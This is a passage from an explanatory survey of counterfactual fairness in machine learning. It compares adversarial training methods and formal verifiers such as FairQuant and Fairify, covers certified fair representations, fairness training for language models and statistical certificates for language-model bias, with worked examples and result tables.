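| COMPAS | Standard | 68% | 17% | 4% |
| COMPAS | Adversarial | 68% | 14% | 4% |
| COMPAS | Causal adversarial | 67% | 10% | 4% |
| COMPAS | CAPIFY | 63% | 1% | 4% |
| Linear | Standard | 68% | 43% | 18% |
| Linear | Adversarial | 59% | 90% | 26% |
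| Linear | Causal adversarial | 59% | 90% | 26% |
| Linear | CAPIFY | 62% | 15% | 9% |

On Adult, adversarial training changed neither the unfair share nor the fragile share, so this is a weak test of whether robustness brings fairness. CAPIFY provides clearer evidence that fairness can improve without a gain in robustness. On Adult and COMPAS, it removed most of the unfairness while the fragile share stayed at 4% to 5%.

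On the linear data, adversarial training more than doubled the unfair share, but it also made the classifier less accurate and less robust, so the training itself seems to have gone wrong. The researchers gave every method ten passes through the data and set all penalty weights to 1, so better tuning might help. In another simulation, based on loan applications, adversarial training reduced the fragile share from 23% to 16%, as intended, and the unfair share also fell, from 35% to 27%. Robustness and fairness can therefore improve together, but most of the unfairness remained.

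Including the twins in the ball also did not ensure fairness. Causal adversarial training uses the same ball as CAPIFY, yet it did not improve fairness on Adult and failed badly on the linear data. Ehyaei and colleagues attribute its poor accuracy to known problems with adversarial training, and note that it may produce irregular decision boundaries when there are many features. Smoothing the classifier without considering twins can also make it less fair. A penalty that only discouraged uneven changes raised the unfair share on COMPAS to 32%.

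CAPIFY worsens predictions more than the accuracy figures suggest. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones, fell from 0.53 to 0.49 on Adult and from 0.35 to 0.25 on COMPAS. The fairness figures depend on the causal model being correct, because the researchers used the same causal model to train CAPIFY and to compute the twins for the test.

### Letting the attack change sensitive information

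Yurochkin, Bower and Sun developed sensitive subspace robustness (SenSR), a form of adversarial training that needs a fair metric but not a full causal model. The attack can change sensitive information with little penalty, but other changes are penalized more. Its effect depends on which changes the metric treats as sensitive. In the admissions example, if only changes to A carry no penalty, the attack can turn the applicant's record into the attribute flip with A = 1 and X = 5. If the metric also allows X to rise by two whenever A rises by one, the attack can reach the twin with a score of 7.

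Someone has to supply the direction that links A to X, and estimating it from differences between the groups has the same weaknesses as building twins with a regression.

### Can fairness make a classifier less robust?

Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that some fairness constraints make classifiers easier to attack. They define fairness as equal error rates across groups, not as counterfactual fairness. They explain the conflict with a simple model in which each person has one feature and the classifier chooses only a threshold.

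Suppose a classifier has to tell two equally large groups apart. The feature has a mean of -1 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first group, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 in the second. According to the formulas in the paper, the most accurate threshold is about 0.49, which misclassifies 7% of the first group and 43% of the second. Equalizing the error rates requires a threshold of -0.5, which misclassifies 31% of each group.

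The new threshold is closer to the center of the first group, where people are densely packed, so a small change can push many more of them across it. A developer who wanted robustness against changes of up to 0.1 would move the threshold the other way, to about 0.59. Tran and colleagues prove that, in this model, the threshold with equal error rates puts people closer to the decision boundary, on average, than any other threshold between the two means.

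The same pattern appeared in neural networks that classified images. Strengthening the fairness penalty reduced the average distance to the decision boundary. On a set of face photographs, the rate of boundary errors (correct predictions that a small attack can change) was up to 9% higher in the fair networks than in ordinary ones. This happens partly because ordinary loss functions give great weight to badly misclassified examples, which pull the boundary toward them. Capping the loss for such examples made the fair networks less vulnerable.

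This result can't be applied directly to counterfactual fairness. On Adult and COMPAS, CAPIFY made classifiers much fairer to twins while barely changing the fragile share, and on the linear data it halved the fragile share. But CAPIFY also penalizes sensitivity to small changes, so these results don't show the effect of training for counterfactual fairness alone.

### Training language models on matched prompts

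Logit pairing can train toxicity classifiers to ignore a swapped word. But a chatbot's answer is a whole text, and two good answers may share few words, so Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared answers mainly by quality in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is Black or white, or female or male.

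They started with a small language model that they had fine-tuned only on prompts without demographic references, then trained it by reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and training reinforces the answers that score above the average for that prompt.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more helpful but more biased, partly because of the reward model. When Demir and colleagues scored the same answer under both versions of a prompt, it usually got a higher score under the white or male version (in 69% of comparisons for race and 74% for gender). A constant bonus for one version would do no harm, because training only compares answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also gave answers a small bonus when it scored them under the prompt the model had written them for, which trains the model to tailor its answers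 to each group.

Demir and colleagues tested four remedies:

- Response matching penalizes differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts.
- Reward symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts, with gendered or racial words swapped as needed, and averages the scores.
- Reward expectation matching pushes the average scores of the answers to the two prompts together.
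- The transformed version of reward expectation matching scores both sets of answers under the same prompt. For example, it rewrites the answers to the male prompt to refer to a woman, and compares them with the answers to the female prompt.

Three language models judged the answers for differences in substance, tone and assumed ability, and for unnecessary comments about race or gender. They gave the transformed version the highest scores. Averaging has a weakness, because it ranks an answer with scores of 10 and 2 above one with scores of 5 and 5. Response matching did well on questions with fixed answers but much worse on open-ended ones, where the two answers began alike and then diverged, so testing only yes-or-no decisions would not have revealed the problem.

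All four remedies slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. In the transformed version, a stronger penalty further reduced the bias in yes-or-no decisions but lowered the reward and the judges' scores.

The remedies apply only to pairs labeled invariant. Another language model assigned the labels, following a policy written with domain experts. It labeled 1,737 pairs as invariant, such as requests for cooking instructions; 379 as dependent, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers; and 466 as agnostic, because answering the two prompts alike or differently would be reasonable. When the researchers trained on a mixture of all three kinds, exempting the dependent and agnostic pairs preserved the quality of answers to dependent prompts, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it.

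The exemption deals with asymmetric counterfactuals directly, but the labels are judgments that people can dispute, as Demir and colleagues acknowledge. The pairs are also made by flipping an attribute, so the training doesn't address the indirect effects of group membership.

### How a verifier bounds a network's outputs

Training can reduce violations, but only a proof can rule them out. A verifier calculates limits on a network's output for a whole region of inputs at once. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, illustrate this with a tiny network that makes hiring decisions. Its inputs are an interview score x₁ from 1 to 5, gender x₂ (0 for women and 1 for men), and years of experience x₃ from 0 to 5. It computes:

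h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2x₃)

h₂ = max(0, -0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.4x₃)

o = 0.2h₁ - h₂

The network accepts an applicant if o is greater than 0.

The simplest method replaces every number with a range. For women, h₁ lies between 2 and 16, and h₂ between 0 and 1.8. The output must therefore lie between 0.2 × 2 - 1.8 = -1.4 and 0.2 × 16 - 0 = 3.2. These limits are valid but loose, because they combine the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, a combination no applicant has. The true outputs run from -0.2 to 2.52.

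FairQuant, the program by Kim and colleagues, tracks how each quantity depends on x₁ and x₃ for as long as possible, which narrows the limits to -0.2 and 2.64. Such limits contain every true output. If both limits are positive, the network provably accepts everyone in the region. If they have opposite signs, the result is inconclusive and the verifier has to examine smaller regions.

### Why one large ball fails

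Suppose an auditor wants to prove that changing the gender field never changes a hiring decision. They could give a robustness verifier a ball large enough to contain every applicant, but the verifier would then check whether all applicants get the same decision. Any useful classifier would fail this test for reasons unrelated to gender. For example, among applicants with five years of experience, the network rejects both women and men with an interview score of 1 and accepts both with a score of 5.

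FairQuant instead calculates separate limits for women and men with the same ranges of interview scores and experience. If both groups' limits are above zero or both are below it, changing the gender field can't change anyone's decision within those ranges. If one group's limits are above zero and the other's are below, the change reverses every decision. Otherwise, FairQuant splits the ranges and repeats the calculation.

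For the full range of applicants, the limits are inconclusive. FairQuant therefore splits the interview score, which influences the output most. With scores of 4 or 5, the output lies between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.0 and 2.36 for men. The network accepts all of these applicants, so this step certifies 12 of the 30 pairs of otherwise identical applicants. Another split certifies the 6 pairs with a score of 3.

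All the failures are among the remaining 12 pairs. Calculating the outputs directly shows that the network treats the man and the woman differently in 6 of these pairs, always in favor of the woman. For example, with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience, a woman gets an output of 0.12 and a man gets -0.48.

In every region that FairQuant certifies as fair, all applicants of either gender get the same decision, so each certificate is a robustness proof for a small region in which gender can change freely. FairQuant succeeds where the large ball fails because it checks many small regions separately.

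The same feature limits what FairQuant can prove. P never uses A, so no attribute flip can change its decision. But any region that contains scores on both sides of 6 includes both decisions, so FairQuant would classify it as undecided. Repeated splitting would make the undecided region very small but would not eliminate it, unless the scores were whole numbers.

### Proofs for every possible input

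*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) uses a different kind of proof that avoids this limitation. It gives a constraint solver two copies of the same network and has it search for a pair of inputs that differ only in the protected attribute but receive opposite predictions. If no such pair exists, the network has attribute-flip invariance for every possible input. P would pass immediately because both copies would receive the same test score.

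Verification can require a lot of computation. Each unit of the form max(0, z) can be on or off, so a network with n such units can have up to 2ⁿ cases to check. Biswas and Rajan's tool, Fairify, divides the inputs into regions and removes units that are always off within a region. If the problem is still too hard, it can also remove units that are almost always off. A proof that relies on this second step applies only to the simplified network, which the developer can then use in place of the original.

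Kim and colleagues compared the two tools on 32 networks with a limit of 30 minutes each. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages of possible inputs that each tool certified as fair.

| Data | Protected attribute | Networks | Fairify | FairQuant | FairQuant's longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | Age | 8 | 1% to 77% | 84% to 96% | 71 seconds |
| German Credit | Age | 5 | 0% to 99% | 33% to 99.8% | 32 seconds |
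| Adult | Gender | 12 | 0% to 0.6% | 19% to 91% | 8 minutes |
| COMPAS | Race | 7 | 0% to 80% | 97% to 98% | 101 seconds |

The comparison somewhat favors FairQuant, because Fairify stops working on a region once it finds a failure there and was not designed to report percentages. On one German Credit network, Fairify found failures in 194 of 201 regions and so certified only 3% of the inputs, whereas FairQuant certified 58%. But FairQuant also found failures in all 32 networks, while Fairify found them in only 20. Fairify ran out of memory on the largest COMPAS network, which had 10,000 hidden units.

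Kim and colleagues also tried α-β-CROWN, a leading robustness verifier. They merged two copies of a network, one for each group, so that the verifier could compare matching applicants. It found failures within seconds but did not show how common they were. The paper gives no figures for this comparison. With the right setup, a robustness verifier can detect violations of attribute-flip invariance, which is enough for an auditor who wants a yes-or-no answer. FairQuant has the advantage of also measuring how much of the input space is affected.

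These percentages are shares of possible inputs, not of actual applicants. One German Credit network has more than 435 trillion possible inputs, most of which probably resemble no real applicant. A certificate for 98% of them could still leave out a large share of actual applicants if those applicants were concentrated in the other 2%. Kim and colleagues say auditors could weight inputs by how common they are.

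A more serious limitation for counterfactual fairness is that both tools certify only how a network responds when the protected attribute is flipped in its input. A network that never receives race would get a perfect certificate even if, like the COMPAS classifiers that Valério and colleagues audited, it often treated people differently from their causal twins. A proof that comes with the trained network, as in *Correct-By-Construction*, also depends on which people count as similar.

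### Certificates for one person at a time

Local certificates cover the people similar to one particular person. Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, divide the work among a regulator, an organization that prepares the data, and an organization that makes predictions:

1. The regulator writes a rule for who counts as similar. For example, two people may be similar if they differ only in race and by small amounts in numerical features.
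2. The data producer trains an encoder, a network that turns each record into a list of numbers, so that similar people get nearly the same numbers.
3. For a given person, the producer calculates a radius that covers the encoded versions of everyone similar to them.
4. The organization making predictions proves that its classifier is locally robust within that radius.

The last step is an ordinary robustness proof, and the organization that carries it out doesn't need to see the original record or know the similarity rule. In this system, fairness does become robustness at a positive radius, but only because the encoder already maps records that the regulator considers similar to nearby points.

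Ruoss and colleagues compared their training method with an ordinary encoder. In the table, "categories" means that two people can count as similar even if they differ in certain categorical attributes, such as race. "Categories and noise" also allows small differences in numerical attributes.

| Data | Similar people differ in | Certified, ordinary | Certified, fair training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, fair training |
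|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Categories | 79.9% | 100% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Adult | Categories and noise | 47.5% | 97.6% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| COMPAS | Categories | 90.9% | 100% | 65.6% | 66.3% |
| COMPAS | Categories and noise | 30.9% | 75.6% | 65.6% | 63.7% |
| Law school | Categories | 25.6% | 51.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Law school | Categories and noise | 11.6% | 28.9% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

Certifying changes in categories alone barely reduced accuracy. Adding a small radius made certification harder everywhere, and on COMPAS it left about a quarter of people without a certificate even after fair training. Some of those people may still get the same prediction as everyone similar to them, because the radius in step 3 can also cover points that correspond to no similar person. The low figures for the law-school data are partly due to a weaker fairness penalty during training.

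These certificates cover attribute flips, with or without noise, but the rules can be more flexible. One rule for the law-school data compares people by their quantiles on certain attributes to counter disadvantages between social groups. This resembles matching people by rank across groups, so it comes closer to a causal twin than a flip does. Fair training raised the certified share under this rule from 56.5% to 76.9% without reducing accuracy.

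Wicker and colleagues instead certify a metric ball. They draw a box around the ball and calculate limits on the output within the box, which gives an upper bound on how much the output can change among similar people. The calculation takes about as much work as two ordinary predictions, so an institution could check each decision as it makes it.

They also extend the bound to populations that resemble the one in the data, as when an institution trains a model on Californians and uses it in North Carolina. The extended bound covers every population that could result from changing the original people's records by a limited average distance. It holds on average, so a few individuals could still experience larger changes.

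The table compares methods for training models to predict employment from US census data, with gender as the protected attribute. Outputs range from 0 to 1, so a bound near 1 guarantees nothing.

| Training | Accuracy | Average bound, people tested | Average bound, similar populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 74.3% | 0.247 | 0.639 |
| Penalty on the bound for each person | 74.3% | 0.040 | 0.178 |
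| Penalty on the bound for similar populations | 72.4% | 0.000 | 0.067 |

Leaving gender out gave an accuracy of 80.9%, but the bound for similar populations was 0.999. SenSR improved on this, and penalizing the bound directly gave much stronger guarantees at the same accuracy as SenSR. This doesn't prove that SenSR's predictions are less fair, because training against a bound makes the network easier to verify as well as more stable, and SenSR relies on attacks instead. On a separate income prediction task, SenSR's average bound for the people tested was 0.895, which could reflect unfair predictions, a loosely calculated bound, or both.

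Local certificates are far easier to obtain than proofs over every possible input. Wicker and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a network with 32 hidden units for global fairness took up to 12 hours on a machine with several GPUs. Their most demanding method trained a network with 4,096 units in less than an hour on a laptop. But their bounds loosen as networks grow, and they acknowledge that their models are still smaller than some that institutions might use.

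Such a certificate covers a causal twin only if twins are similar under the metric. Even then, the box can make it impossible to certify a fair classifier like Q.

### Statistical certificates for language models

Large language models are too complex for methods that calculate limits on a model's outputs, and developers often don't disclose their parameters. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses random sampling. An auditor defines a distribution of prompts, draws independent samples, and counts how often the model behaves acceptably. A standard formula, the Clopper-Pearson interval, then gives confidence limits on the true probability of acceptable behavior.

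For example, if a model passed all 300 sampled tests, the auditor could state with 95% confidence that it would pass at least 98.8% of tests drawn from the same distribution. This certificate allows occasional failures, and it could be wrong. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that it is the strongest practical guarantee for current models, because attackers can always find a prompt that causes a failure.

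Their main contribution is a programming language, also called Lumos, for describing the prompt distributions. It represents possible prompt content as a graph of related items, samples part of the graph, and turns that part into text or images. The programs can express comparisons between prompts, so an auditor can check whether answers stay unbiased when prompts mention different groups. Earlier work by some of the same researchers introduced such certificates for counterfactual fairness, including for prompts that contain random attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. According to Demir and colleagues, that work uses a bias detector to assess the answers, so the detector's mistakes affect the result.

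The auditor's choice of prompts matters at least as much as the number of samples. An auditor who tested thousands of the simple name swaps that Vohra and Ravikiran criticized would get an excellent certificate but learn little about how the models treat real applicants. These comparisons, like Fairify's, cover only attribute flips.

### Proving fairness to causal twins

Existing verifiers could check causal twins if auditors changed which inputs the verifiers compare. In the admissions example, Fairify requires the two copies of the classifier to receive the same test score. An auditor could instead require the copy with A = 1 to receive a score two points higher than the copy with A = 0.

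The solver would find a failure for P, such as scores of 5 and 7, but none for Q. FairQuant could make the same comparison by shifting the range of test scores for one group. These proofs would cover every possible applicant without a perturbation radius.

They would still depend on the equation X = U + 2A. An auditor unsure of the causal model could run the verifier for each plausible version, but the results may conflict. For example, Q would pass under this equation and fail under the model in which the order of applicants reverses between groups.
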